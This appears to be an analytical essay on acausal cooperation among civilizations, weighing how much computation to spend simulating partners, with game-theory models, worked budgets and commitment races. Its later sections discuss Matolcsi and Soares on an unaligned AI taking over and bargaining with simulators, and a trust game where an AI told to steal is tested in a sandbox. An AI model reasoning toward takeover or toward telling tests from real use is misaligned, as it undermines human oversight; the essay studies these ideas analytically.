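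Critch returned to the subject in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026). The title refers to the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people coordinate when they can't communicate. For example, two people who have agreed to meet in Paris, but not where or when, will probably both go to the Eiffel Tower at noon. Critch asks which answer to a moral question most civilizations would choose if they were all trying to choose the same one. He argues that they would choose "stealing is bad" over "stealing is good", because there is a short, general argument that societies need stable control of resources, and civilizations would expect one another to notice it. Adding more participants can make the common answer easier to guess, as it is easier to predict a traffic jam than who will be in it.

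The essay doesn't reverse his earlier view. He reaches these answers by reasoning alone, though he lists simulation, along with reasoning and discussion, as a way to explore shared morality. In discussion, he also described simulations as a special case of proofs.

Some readers doubted that these norms are as general as Critch thinks. One described a civilization made of countless agents that all serve a single superintelligence. These agents might stop one another and take one another's resources whenever that was efficient, and might never face the question of theft. Another thought a civilization that robs outsiders would treat stealing from its members and stealing from strangers as separate questions. Critch replied that stealing between groups is still stealing, at a larger scale. He accepts that some questions are much harder to answer this way, such as human disputes about sex and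 gender, which depend on the biology and history of one species.

A civilization could use this kind of reasoning to learn how to avoid wronging most of its partners, but it is less useful for finding out what they want most. A species that most values a particular form of music, or the survival of a particular kind of family, got that value from its own history, and a general argument about civilizations probably wouldn't predict it.

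### How much detail a prediction can skip

Critch's remark about simulations helps show how much computation it takes to find such values. Running a program to the end is one way to prove what it will output, and a method that takes less computation exists only if there is a shorter proof. The physicist Stephen Wolfram suggested that many complex systems have no shorter proof. He calls them computationally irreducible, because the only way to find out what they will do is to follow them step by step. *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* explains that this would leave scientists exploring computer models instead of looking for equations they can solve. If a civilization's history is irreducible, predicting it exactly takes as much computation as simulating it in full.

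Wolfram studied cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each hold a simple state, such as black or white. At every step, a rule sets each cell's new state based on its own and its neighbors' previous states. Some rules produce extremely complicated patterns. One such rule, rule 110, can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can.

A prediction is often useful without being exact. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for simpler rules that reproduce only the large-scale behavior of an automaton, a method called coarse-graining. They replaced each block of cells with a single cell and looked for a new rule that, applied to the simplified starting row, would give the same result as running the original rule and then simplifying the outcome. If a block has ten cells and one step of the new rule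 stands for ten steps of the old one, each cell update replaces a hundred.

Coarse-graining rules have been found for automata in all of Wolfram's classes, including the most complex. *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) describes how some irreducible automata became predictable at the larger scale and how rule 110 turned into a much simpler system. A coarse-grained automaton can itself be irreducible, but simulating it still takes fewer operations than simulating the original.

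Physics has many examples of this. The roughly 10^25 molecules in an office each move chaotically, and nobody can predict the path of any one of them beyond a few collisions, as *Prediction* (2010) notes, but the temperature and pressure of the air are easy to predict. Tallinn draws on this when he argues that individual atoms probably don't matter to what people think and do, so a simulator could leave them out. It is harder to say whether a simulator could also leave out individual people.

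Language models predict what people write, and to some extent what they would choose, without simulating anyone's brain. But they learn from an enormous record of human behavior, and a civilization has no such record of its acausal partners. It could instead train similar models on its own past, on other species it has met and on the results of detailed simulations.

Automata and air are also much simpler than societies, and coarse-graining only works if the discarded details don't affect the result the simulators want. If the values of mature civilizations depend mostly on broad pressures, such as the need for large groups to cooperate, a statistical model may predict them well, as it can temperature. If they depend on accidents, such as who founded a religion or which team built the first powerful AI, no simplified model can predict the values of a particular partner. A detailed simulation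 could do so only if the simulators knew the partner's exact starting conditions, which they don't.

The distribution of values could still be predictable in that case, and cooperation through correlation requires nothing more. This favors models that use little computation, provided that they get the frequency of the accidents right. A civilization would have trouble knowing whether they did. It could test such a model against its own past and any species within its reach, but there may be few of these real cases, and they may not resemble its partners. It could also compare the model with as many detailed simulated histories as it wanted, although it would miss any errors that both share. A thousand detailed histories would take about 10^39 operations, or 10^-34 of the budget.

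## What knowing a partner is worth

A thousand detailed histories would take a negligible part of a galaxy's computing budget, but a civilization has no reason to run even one unless the result could change what it does. Decision theorists measure that reason by the value of information. This is how well an agent can expect to do if it learns a fact before choosing, minus how well it can expect to do if it chooses without learning it. If state *i* of the world has probability p_i, and action *a* yields u(a, i) in that state, then

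**value of information = Σ p_i max_a u(a, i) − max_a Σ p_i u(a, i)**

In the term before the minus sign, the agent picks the best action for each state, while in the term after it, the agent has to pick one action for all states.

### A gift to one of two kinds of partner

Suppose a civilization gives 1% of its resources to promote the values of a partner who is equally likely to care about music or mathematics. A gift that matches the partner's values is worth 1, and a mismatched gift is worth 0.2. If the civilization has to guess, its gift is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 on average. If it knew the partner's values, the gift would be worth 1, so perfect knowledge adds 0.4 of a matching gift's value.

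That figure limits how much the civilization should spend on finding out. If the research uses up 40% of the gift, the remaining 60% goes to the right cause and is worth 0.6, the same as the guess. The civilization should therefore spend at most 40% of the gift, or 0.4% of its resources, on research. For the budget of 10^73 operations, that is 4 × 10^70 operations, enough for about 4 × 10^34 detailed histories. A civilization that learned nearly everything from the first thousand histories would stop long before this limit.

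The most that knowledge can add depends on how uncertain the civilization is. If it is already 90% sure that the partner prefers music, its guess is worth 0.92 and perfect knowledge adds only 0.08. With *n* equally likely kinds, perfect knowledge adds 0.8 × (1 − 1/*n*), which approaches 0.8 as *n* grows. Imperfect research adds less. For example, a study that identifies the right one of two equally likely kinds 80% of the time raises the gift's value by 0.24, to 0.84. If every partner would welcome the same gift, as Critch expects they would welcome respect for boundaries, learning about a particular partner adds nothing.

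The partner receives this extra value. The giver benefits only if other civilizations also study their partners before giving, because then the gifts it receives are better chosen. Under evidential reasoning, its decision to do the research is evidence that the others do it too. If they are 50 percentage points more likely to do the research when it does, it can expect the gifts it receives to improve by 0.2 instead of 0.4. If they are only one point more likely, the expected improvement is 0.004.

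If the civilization does the research with resources it would otherwise have used for itself, and values a matched gift as much as the same resources used at home, it should devote at most 0.2% of its resources to the research in the first case and 0.004% in the second. These limits rise in proportion if a matched gift is worth more than that, as it usually must be for cooperation to be worthwhile. The case for research also depends on a narrower correlation than the case for giving does. Two civilizations might both conclude that they should help strangers, while only one concludes that it should study them carefully.

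### Gains from trade under uncertainty

The example fixes the size of the gift, but a civilization would also have to decide how much to give. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* treats this as a bargaining problem among many players, each in its own universe. Each player's type covers its values and what it can do. All players start with the same probabilities for the types and update on their own type, so a player of type *t* assigns some probability p(t′|t) to any other player being of type t′.

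Treutlein makes two simplifying assumptions. Each player's utility is a sum of contributions from all players, which suits someone who wants to maximize total well-being but not someone who cares about average well-being across all universes. And only types matter, so no player favors a particular universe. When the number of players is large, what a player does for its own values at home becomes negligible compared with what everyone else does. A compromise then benefits type *t* if

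**Σ p(t′|t) × G(t′) ≥ p(t|t) × L**

where the sum covers all types other than *t*. G(t′) is how much more a player of type t′ does for *t*'s values under the compromise, and L is how much less a player of type *t* does for them. The loss carries the weight p(t|t) because a player who compromises has evidence that others of its own type do too. If it thinks a quarter of the other players are of the other type and three-quarters are of its own, the gain per player has to be at least three times the loss. If it is certain that everyone shares its type, no trade is possible.

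Treutlein considers two types of player, each able to invest in either type's values with diminishing returns. The players settle on the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of their gains over having no deal. If returns grow with the square root of investment, the gain over serving only one's own values is √(1 + (p/(1−p))²) − 1, where *p* is the probability that another player is of the other type. The table's logarithmic column assumes for illustration that a share *x* of a civilization's resources yields ln(1 + 1,000,000*x*).

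| Probability that another player is of the other type | Gain, square-root returns | Gain, logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 41% | 90% |
| 1/4 | 5.4% | 28% |
| 1/10 | 0.6% | 8.5% |
| 1/100 | 0.005% | 0.6% |

With square-root returns, the gain from trade falls roughly with the square of the other type's probability once that probability is small. Armstrong called this a double decrease because, as the other type becomes less likely, each side gives it less and expects less in return. With logarithmic returns, a player loses little by giving away some of its resources, so trade remains worthwhile at much lower probabilities.

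The table also shows why accurate beliefs are valuable. With square-root returns, civilizations give away 10% of their resources if they believe the probability is 1/4, and half if they believe it is 1/2. If they all act on 1/4 when the truth is 1/2, they gain 26% instead of 41%. If they all act on 1/2 when the truth is 1/4, they end up 6% worse off than if nobody had cooperated.

Suppose both possibilities are equally likely. Without further information, the civilizations do best by acting on 3/8. Learning the truth would raise their expected result by 2.7%. Because returns grow with the square root of resources, it would be worth giving up to about 5% of their resources to learn it. This ceiling is more than ten times the 0.4% in the earlier example, mainly because the gifts are much larger.

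In Treutlein's model, a player can account for doubts about whether others reason similarly enough to cooperate by adjusting its probabilities for their types. If only half of the other type cooperates, for instance, its contribution counts half as much, and with square-root returns the gain from trade falls to about a quarter of what it would be under full cooperation. DiGiovanni objects that choices correlate more strongly among the like-minded. This has the same effect because it gives the loss more weight relative to the gain.

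The model also implies that a civilization has to predict more than its partners' values. Treutlein proves that cooperators reach an outcome nobody can improve on without hurting someone else only if they all maximize the same weighted sum of their utilities. Each therefore has to work out, without communicating, which weights the others will use. He thinks the Nash bargaining solution might be obvious enough for them all to choose it. But a subgroup can sometimes do better by leaving the general compromise and cooperating only among themselves, so a civilization may also have to predict who will stay in. The model assumes that all players start from the same probabilities, and Treutlein says that relaxing this assumption is important future work. Civilizations that learned about the universe from different samples might well start from different probabilities.

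### Simulating an opponent at a price

In Treutlein's model, players hold beliefs but can't give up payoff to improve them. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can give up some payoff to simulate the other and learn exactly what it will do.

Their main example is a trust game. Alice has $100,000 in savings and could let an AI from a company called Bobble manage it. If the AI is honest, it earns $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split. If Bobble has instructed it to steal, Bobble takes all $150,000. Alice expects theft, so she walks away and nobody earns anything. Now suppose she can pay $7,000 to run the AI in a test environment first, and the AI can't tell the test from real use. The game then has a new equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. Bobble chooses theft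 7% of the time, and Alice runs the test five times out of six and otherwise trusts the AI without testing it. On average, she gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000.

In this equilibrium, the value of information is exactly $7,000, the cost of the test. If it were higher, Alice would always test, so Bobble would never steal and she would learn nothing from the test. If it were lower, she would never test, and Bobble would always steal. Kovařík and colleagues prove that the value of information equals the cost of simulation in any equilibrium where a player simulates sometimes but not always.

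Alice tests Bobble five times out of six whether a test costs $7,000 or $7, because at that rate Bobble gains as much from honesty as from stealing. When tests are cheaper, Bobble steals less often, and Alice's average spending on tests falls from about $5,800 to about $6. For a civilization in a similar position, the computation used for prediction would depend more on how much computation one accurate prediction takes than on how much was at stake. That amount is tiny compared with a galaxy's computing capacity, unless the prediction requires emulating a mature peer.

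Kovařík and colleagues show that easy simulation makes possible an outcome that is better for both players whenever lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation. It can also destroy cooperation. In another of their examples, two people can found a startup that would earn each of them 100 units. One of them would protect the joint account with a four-letter password. The other could try to guess it and steal the money, but there are 456,976 possible passwords and a wrong guess leads to prison, so the partnership is safe. If the other founder can easily simulate the choice of password, theft is certain to succeed. The first founder foresees this and refuses to start the business, so neither earns the 100 units.

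Acausal partners can't rob each other, and some of the paper's assumptions fit distant civilizations badly. In its model, only one player can simulate the other, the simulation is always accurate, and the simulated player can't tell that it is in a simulation. Two mature civilizations would each try to predict the other from incomplete knowledge.

Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, consider two players who watch a simulation of their own encounter together before they act. The simulated players first watch a simulation of their own, and so on, with a small chance at each level, say 1%, that the device fails to run a deeper simulation. No player can tell whether it is real or simulated. This game is equivalent to one that the players repeat indefinitely, so cooperation can be an equilibrium even in a prisoner's dilemma. For example, each player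 can cooperate unless a simulation has shown the other defecting. A single simulation without deeper levels doesn't help, because players who have watched one know that they are real and can safely defect. The game also has bad equilibria, in which a player uses the same threat of defection to extort an unfair deal. At a 1% chance of failure, the device simulates 99 encounters on average for each real one. Both players also have to see the same simulations, which civilizations that cannot exchange signals could not arrange directly.

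### Payments that miss their target

A civilization that wants to benefit one particular partner may have to pick it out from billions of candidates. If *b* bits of information about the partner's identity remain unresolved, there are about 2^b equally likely candidates. If the civilization divides resources evenly among them, the intended partner gets only about 1/2^b of the total, which is about a thousandth at 10 bits and a billionth at 30 bits. One percent of the light of a galaxy as bright as 26 billion Suns equals the output of 260 million Suns, but with 30 bits unresolved, the partner's share is only about a quarter of one Sun's output. Each further bit the civilization resolves doubles that share.

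This dilution was central to a dispute between David Matolcsi and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), Matolcsi proposed that if humanity survives the creation of superintelligent AI, it should simulate many societies that are about to build one. If an AI took over in a simulation but left its makers alive and free on their own planet, the simulators would give it ten real planets. An AI that took over in reality couldn't tell whether it was in a simulation, so giving up one planet to spare its makers would be a sensible bet. Matolcsi regards this as essentially acausal trade between the worlds where humanity survives and the worlds where it doesn't.

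Soares objected that the survivors wouldn't know what to offer. One AI might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks, and the survivors can't see which kind took over elsewhere. He compared their problem to guessing the positions of gas molecules that started in the corner of a box. Hardly any plausible arrangement would return to the corner if time ran backward, and guessing the arrangement ten minutes earlier and working forward hardly helps. To narrow the possibilities as much as physics does, he argued, the survivors might have to simulate the universe almost from the Big Bang, which no computer inside that universe could do in full detail.

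Matolcsi replied that the offer works even if the simulators get the AI's values wrong. In his example, only two AIs exist, one real and one simulated, and they want different things. Each knows that by giving up a planet it will lose one planet if it is real and gain ten if it is simulated. Neither knows which it is, so he expects both to give up the planet.

Soares answered that a real AI would have a reason to think it was real. If the simulators could have chosen any of 2^N sets of circumstances, the chance that they simulated the AI's exact circumstances is smaller by a factor of 2^N, unless they ran about 2^N simulations. By this reasoning, an AI that cares only about the number of planets would refuse an offer of ten planets for one once N exceeded about 3.3. Matolcsi countered that the AI can't tell how likely its circumstances are in reality either, so the same factor applies to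 both hypotheses and cancels out. If half of all civilizations survive and each survivor runs two simulations of a takeover, then two-thirds of AIs that take over are in simulations, regardless of details such as their makers' eye color. Neither persuaded the other, and they discussed letting judges settle a $100 bet.

Matolcsi and Soares each seem to be right about part of the problem. If the simulators chose circumstances with the same frequencies as reality, the AI's exact details would be equally surprising on either hypothesis, and N would cancel, as Matolcsi says. But if the simulators' guesses are spread more widely than the real cases, that excess doesn't cancel, and Soares's argument about the gas gives a reason to think it is large. To use the excess against the offer, though, an AI would have to know which details are more common in reality, and one that has only just taken over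 may have no way to calculate that.

The same distinction applies to cooperation through correlation. Suppose a million kinds of partner exist and a civilization divides its gift evenly among them. Each kind receives only a millionth of the gift, but a million kinds of civilization are doing the same, so nothing is lost. If the civilization's model instead contains a billion kinds and only a million exist, 99.9% of the gift is wasted. Ten more bits of information about the distribution would make the gift about a thousand times more useful, so such information is worth nearly the whole gift, though it can't be worth more.

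### When knowing more makes things worse

Free information can't harm an agent on average if nobody else is predicting its choices, because the agent can always ignore the information. It can do harm when others choose their actions based on what the agent will know. The table shows a small example from Kovařík and colleagues, with the simulator's payoff first in each cell.

| | Other player chooses L | Other player chooses R |
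|---|---|---|
| Simulator chooses U | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Simulator chooses D | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the other player always does better with L, so the simulator chooses D and gets 2. But if the simulator is going to simulate the other player, the other player can choose R, knowing that the simulator's best response is U. The simulator then gets 1 and the other player gets 2. With free simulation, both outcomes are equilibria, but if the simulator always simulates, only the second remains, which is worse for the simulator.

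*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) generalizes this to agents that learn about one another over time. Kokotajlo considers agents that judge actions only by their consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Such an agent gives in to any commitment it has learned of, because by then giving in is its best option. An agent therefore does better by committing before it learns what others have committed to. In the game of chicken, where two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins. Distant civilizations share no clock, so what matters for them is the order in which each learns about the other.

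Suppose two civilizations can share 100 units, but get nothing if their demands add up to more than 100. The first has committed to demanding 80. If the second learns this by simulating the first, the best it can do is demand 20. If the second had instead committed to demanding 50 without simulating the first, and the first had predicted this, the first would have demanded only 50, and the second would have received 30 more units. But if neither simulates the other and both demand 80, they both get nothing.

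Kokotajlo describes two AIs that each commit to punishing anyone who demands more than a fair share. Because they use slightly different formulas for fairness, they end up at war. All the agents would be better off if everyone thought longer before committing, but each gains by committing sooner. Kokotajlo was not certain the problem would turn out to be serious.

Carrying out a threat against an acausal partner would mean doing something locally that the partner hates, such as creating the kind of suffering it most wants to prevent. Treutlein argues that coercion should not matter for cooperation through correlation, since nobody makes an explicit threat. He adds that it might still matter if civilizations expect one another to reason like bargainers, and he shows that bargaining under threat can leave players worse off than if they had no deal. Threats are a more direct concern in conditional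 trade.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that a superintelligence could resist being influenced by the other side by making its own commitment before simulating them. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and made only the narrower claim that the scheme would stop small conflicts between commitments from escalating into disaster. An updateless civilization, which follows the policy it would have chosen in advance, can instead simulate the other side first and still refuse to give in to threats, whatever it learns. But *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) points out that updatelessness doesn't remove the incentive to limit how far one's decisions depend on other people's, so the parties can still make incompatible demands.

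Kokotajlo later suggested that an agent could keep thinking about the world but put off considering what hostile agents might do until it had found a good bargaining policy. A civilization that did this would settle its policy on threats before it simulated any mature partner. Until then, it could use statistical models, which need not reveal what any particular civilization has committed to. Detailed simulations of mature partners would be riskier, because a model accurate enough to predict what a partner will give could also predict what it will threaten.

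## How much to spend when returns diminish

In the worked examples above, the value of information limited spending on prediction to 0.4% of a civilization's resources in one case and about 5% in the other. A civilization should usually spend well below that limit, because it learns much more from the first few simulated histories than from later ones. The right amount depends on how quickly the benefit of further histories declines.

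### Balancing ignorance against computation

Suppose a civilization with a budget of B operations simulates n histories of civilizations that might resemble its partners, and each run takes c operations. It uses the results to choose its gifts. After one run it still knows little, so it chooses badly. Let v be the fraction of its budget that it would give up to avoid the resulting loss. Further runs shrink this loss in proportion to n^(-α), where α, the returns exponent, measures how fast ignorance declines. The total cost, in operations, is

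**v × B × n^(-α) + c × n**

As n grows, ignorance costs less and computation costs more. The civilization should add runs until the next one costs as much as it saves. One more run costs c and reduces the loss by about αvB / n^(1+α). Setting these equal gives the best number of runs:

**n\* = (αvB / c)^(1/(1+α))**

Multiplying by c and dividing by B gives the modeling share:

**s = (αv)^(1/(1+α)) × (c/B)^(α/(1+α))**

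At this point the civilization spends α times as much on runs as it loses from its remaining ignorance.

Ordinary averaging corresponds to an α of 1. The average of 100 runs typically misses the true value by a tenth as much as a single run does, because random errors partly cancel. Near the best choice, the loss from a small mistake is proportional to the square of the mistake, so the loss falls to a hundredth. Halving the loss takes twice as many runs, compared with four times as many if α is 0.5 and about a thousand times as many if α is 0.1.

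### Worked figures

For illustration, let v be 1%, which lies between the two limits above. The budget is 10^73 operations, and simulating only the people's brains takes 10^36 per history. The last two rows assume that the simulators also compute the surroundings in detail, which takes 10^50 operations per history.

| α | Operations per history (c) | Histories run (n\*) | Modeling share (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
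| 1 | 10^36 | 3 × 10^17 | 3 × 10^-20 |
| 0.5 | 10^36 | 1 × 10^23 | 1 × 10^-14 |
| 0.1 | 10^36 | 8 × 10^30 | 8 × 10^-7 |
| 1 | 10^50 | 3 × 10^10 | 3 × 10^-13 |
| 0.1 | 10^50 | 2 × 10^18 | 2 × 10^-5 |

Even a share of 3 × 10^-20 of a galaxy's starlight is about 3 × 10^17 watts, roughly twice the sunlight that reaches the Earth. That is enough power to simulate ten complete histories of a human-like species every second for a billion years, with 100 billion people in each history.

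The answer depends most on α, which nobody can measure. Lowering it from 1 to 0.1 raises the share more than ten-trillion-fold, to about one in a million, which happens to be close to a guess by the writer Brian Tomasik. But with the other figures in the first row held fixed, no value of α gives a share above about 5 × 10^-5, because when α is very small, further runs hardly help and the civilization stops early.

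The computation needed per history has a smaller effect. If each history took 10^14 times as much computation, the share would rise ten-million-fold when α is 1, and the civilization would run one ten-millionth as many histories. The stakes matter even less. If the civilization lost everything it had through ignorance, so that v were 100%, the share in the first row would rise only tenfold.

The value of v should include only the loss from ignorance that remains after other methods have been used. If arguments and statistical models had already removed all but a ten-thousandth of the loss, v would be 10^-6, and the civilization would run 3 × 10^15 detailed histories instead of 3 × 10^17.

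Errors that all the runs share, such as a mistake about how brains work, cause a loss that more runs can't reduce. If this loss adds to the loss from random errors, the best number of runs stays the same, because each run still reduces the random loss by as much as before. But the civilization has a reason to make each run more accurate, which would raise c.

### Sample sizes in statistics

Statisticians face a similar problem when they decide how many patients to enroll in a trial or how many products to test. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) developed methods for making such decisions in business by weighing the expected improvement in a decision against the cost of the sample. The textbook chapter *Sample size* also starts from the view that an experiment's value depends on how people plan to use its results. The statistician Dennis Lindley argued for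 choosing the sample size that maximizes expected utility, and Adcock (1997) responded to his paper in *The choice of sample size and the method of expected utility*.

The closest published parallel to the formula comes from medicine. In *Determination of the optimal sample size for a clinical trial*, Stallard, Miller and colleagues (2016) considered a trial that compares two treatments, after which all later patients receive whichever looks better. A larger trial makes the right choice more likely but leaves fewer patients to benefit from it. They proved that when the population is large, the best trial size grows as the square root of the population. If the population is a hundred times larger, the trial should be ten times larger, so it includes a tenth of the previous share of patients. In populations of 1,000 or fewer, the best trial can have fewer than 50 patients.

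With an α of 1, n\* also grows as a square root, in this case of B/c. The loss from a trial that chooses between two treatments shrinks at the same rate as the loss from estimating a quantity by averaging. A trial of n patients is likely to pick the wrong treatment only if the two differ by less than about 1/√n. The chance of so small a difference is proportional to 1/√n, and so is the harm from choosing wrongly. Multiplying the two gives a loss proportional to 1/n. A civilization choosing between two gifts would therefore see similar returns.

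Stallard and colleagues also considered trials where nobody knows how many patients will benefit, for example because a better treatment could arrive at any time. The best trial size then grows as the square root of the expected number of patients. Similarly, a civilization that might not last a billion years could set B to its expected budget, provided that its chance of ending stays constant.

Trial designers have very rarely used such methods, according to the same paper, so there is little practical experience of how well they work.

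### Few samples can be enough

Good decisions often need very little sampling. People's guesses about everyday quantities, such as how long a cake takes to bake, look as if each person had imagined only one or a few possibilities. In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) asked whether this could be sensible, given that imagining possibilities takes time.

They compare the problem to predicting the next flip of a bent coin after a few practice flips. If every degree of bias is equally likely, someone who knew the exact bias would predict correctly 75% of the time. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, one practice flip raises that to 67%, and three raise it to 70%. After an odd number k of practice flips, the shortfall from 75% is 1/(4(k + 2)). For large k this is almost exactly proportional to 1/k, which again gives an α of 1.

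The best number of practice flips depends on how long they take. If each choice takes one second, a person who guesses at random for 100 seconds makes 100 choices and gets about 50 right. Someone who spends an extra second on one practice flip, or sample, before each choice makes only 50 choices, so even perfect accuracy would not beat guessing. Vul and colleagues found that if a wrong answer loses as much as a right one earns, one sample is best whenever acting takes less than ten times as long as sampling. The best number rises as samples take less time, without limit if they take none.

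Sampling uses almost none of a galaxy-scale civilization's computation. After a thousand histories in the first worked case, the civilization still loses 10^68 operations to ignorance. Another thousand histories would take only 10^39 operations and halve that loss, so it should continue even though its gifts are already nearly perfect. It may not bother, though. A civilization that ignored gains smaller than a billionth of its budget would stop after about ten million histories, having used only about 10^-30 of its budget. The figure of 3 × 10^17 histories applies to a civilization that pursues every worthwhile gain, however small.

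### Rare partners that matter greatly

The averaging rule works badly when a few unusual partners account for much of the value. Suppose one civilization in a billion has so many resources that it matters as much as all the others together. A thousand simulated histories would almost certainly include no such civilization, and the simulators would need about three billion to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

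Statisticians face a smaller version of this problem when they decide how many samples to draw. Vul and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that 100 samples are often enough, but that 2,500 or more may be needed to avoid discounting rare events. An outcome that happens one time in a thousand is absent from 100 samples about 90% of the time and from 2,500 samples about 8% of the time.

A civilization that ran 3 × 10^17 histories would see a one-in-a-billion kind of partner about 300 million times, so rare kinds could be a problem only if there were many of them. Suppose kinds are ranked from most to least common and their frequency falls as rank^(-a). After n histories, the fraction of partners whose kind has not yet appeared then shrinks as about n^-(1 - 1/a), so α is 1 - 1/a. If a is 2, α is 0.5. If a is 1.1, α is about 0.09 and the share of computation spent on modeling rises to about one in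 a million. This may be the most plausible way to reach a low α, since history could produce an enormous variety of values with no kind dominating.

The simulators could reduce the problem by choosing which starting conditions to simulate. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* proposes that giving extreme events extra weight may be a rational use of people's limited time and mental resources. A civilization could likewise start half of its histories from conditions that arise only once in a billion, and count each of these as two-billionths of a history when it averages the results. But it would need to know which conditions lead to important partners, and it can't deliberately look for a kind of partner it has never thought of.

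### Separate deals and stored results

Conditional trade may require a separate model of each partner, or at least each kind of partner. Suppose a civilization divides the same total stake evenly among K deals and learns nothing about one deal from the runs for another. With an α of 1, the total number of runs and the share of the budget they use both grow as √K. A trillion deals would take 3 × 10^-14 of the budget, with 3 × 10^11 runs for each.

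If there were 10^35 deals, each would justify only one history, and the share would be 1%, which is the whole stake. With more deals than that, the civilization should stop modeling partners individually. In practice, some of what it learned about one kind of partner would apply to others, so the share should fall between the single-estimate and separate-deal figures.

Storing results, by contrast, lowers the share. The first worked case assumes that the civilization reuses what it learns for its whole lifetime. If it instead repeated its research every year for a billion years, the calculation would be the same as for a billion separate deals, and the share would rise to about 10^-15. If it did separate research at each of 26 billion sunlike stars and never pooled the results, the share would be about 5 × 10^-15.

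It has little reason to do either. A signal crosses a large galaxy in about 100,000 years, which is short compared with a billion years. At a million bits each, summaries of all 3 × 10^17 histories would also fit in about six grams of carbon, with one bit per atom. If the simulators later needed details that the summaries left out, they could rerun a history from its saved starting conditions, though this would take as much computation as the first run.

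Larger operations also gain more from reusing information. Wilson (1975), in *Informational Economies of Scale*, showed that firms able to buy technological information can gain from growing even if their production has no economies of scale. Better information justifies a larger operation, which in turn justifies buying still better information. For a civilization with an α of 1, a budget a hundred times larger justifies ten times as much modeling, so modeling's share of the budget falls to a tenth of what it was. Colonies that pooled their research would therefore each spend less on it.

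### Rivals who must out-model each other

All these calculations assume that a civilization benefits from knowing more, regardless of how much its partners know. In a contest, it may benefit only from knowing more than its opponent. Economists study similar contests in lobbying and arms races.

Suppose two rivals compete for a stake, and a rival that spends x on modeling while the other spends y wins x/(x + y) of it. In equilibrium, each spends a quarter of the stake. If the stake is 1% of a civilization's budget, the civilization spends 0.25% of its budget on modeling, about 10^17 times the share in the first worked case. More efficient simulations don't reduce this share, because the rivals run more of them. Each still wins half the stake, as it would have if both had run only one history. As the number of rivals grows, their combined spending approaches the whole stake.

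Acausal partners may have less reason to compete in this way. Being better at predicting a partner's commitments can leave a civilization worse off, as in Kokotajlo's commitment races. Two rivals who expect to make the same choice can also both hold back, since each can treat its own restraint as evidence of the other's. The contest is more likely between civilizations that are similar enough to bargain but too different for either to expect the other to match its restraint.

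### Simulations meant to change an AI's mind

Some simulations would be useful only in large numbers. Their purpose is to make someone unsure whether they are being simulated, which depends on how many simulated copies of a situation exist for each real one. Stored results can't replace these simulations, because a stored summary contains no one who could be unsure.

Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* proposes that surviving civilizations simulate AI takeovers and reward the AIs that spare their makers. To earn the reward of ten planets, an AI would also have to stop other dangerous AIs and rewrite its own code so that it would let the humans live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It would have to do this before it became capable enough to test whether its world was real. An AI that refused would get, at best, a computer to run on.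 A real AI that accepted this reasoning would be bound by its new code even after it discovered that it was real.

If nobody opposed them, the simulators would need to run few simulations. If they offer an AI ten planets in exchange for one, and the AI wants as many planets as possible, it should cooperate when it thinks the chance that it is in such a simulation is above one in eleven. If 1% of comparable civilizations survive, each survivor needs to run only about ten simulations to reach that chance. Matolcsi proposes that survivors run more if they conclude that their own success was unlikely.

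Survivors would run out of planets to trade long before they ran out of computation. Soares suggested that survival might depend on 75 quantum coin flips all landing the right way, a chance of about one in 4 × 10^22. Each survivor would then need to run about 4 × 10^21 simulations. At 10^36 operations each, the simulations would use only 4 × 10^-16 of one galaxy's computing budget, but the survivors would owe 4 × 10^22 planets. Soares chose 75 because at about that many flips, everything the survivors had would barely buy one star for the losers. Matolcsi thinks the odds of survival are much better, partly because the survivors need only be broadly similar civilizations, not the same people on a luckier branch.

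The survivors might also have to offer much more than a planet. Matolcsi estimates that if sparing humanity delayed an AI's expansion by a year, the AI could lose up to a hundred-millionth of the resources it might have reached, because galaxies would recede out of range or other civilizations would take them. He thinks the survivors could still offer more than that.

A commenter objected that AIs could run simulations too. An AI that had already taken over could simulate its own early days, and in its simulations an AI that ignored the humans would not be harmed. If humans survive in 1% of worlds and run a million simulations in each, AIs in the other 99% need only about 10,000 each to match the total. Each side could then keep adding simulations, as in the contest above. Matolcsi replied that running the simulations would take few resources compared with outbidding the planets humans offered,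 which the AI would also have to do. Some people would give up far more than one planet to save the Earth, while an AI that valued all planets equally would not.

Soares argued that the number of simulations doesn't matter. An AI that adds up its planets across every world it might be in would be indifferent between one simulation that gives it ten million planets and a million that give it ten each. On this view, the survivors could predict the AI's choice by any accurate method, offer it a suitable reward and run almost no simulations. Matolcsi agreed about such an AI but still favors many simulations, because the AI that takes over might instead decide based on how likely it is to be in one, and dividing the same reward among a million simulations takes few extra resources.

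An arms race in simulations therefore requires AIs that count copies of themselves and an opponent that wants to change the count. Neither is certain, but if both existed, the number of runs would depend on the stakes, and the square-root savings would disappear.

These simulations count toward the modeling share only if the civilization also uses them for prediction, which could easily happen. Matolcsi thinks there is about a 50% chance that survivors would need simulations anyway to find out what such AIs want and which of them would spare their makers.

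## Published guesses of the share

The worked shares above range from 3 × 10^-20 to 2 × 10^-5, mostly because they assume different returns exponents. Brian Tomasik, while working on a different question, instead guessed the share directly by considering how much simulation mature civilizations would want to run. His guess was one in a million.

### Tomasik's one in a million

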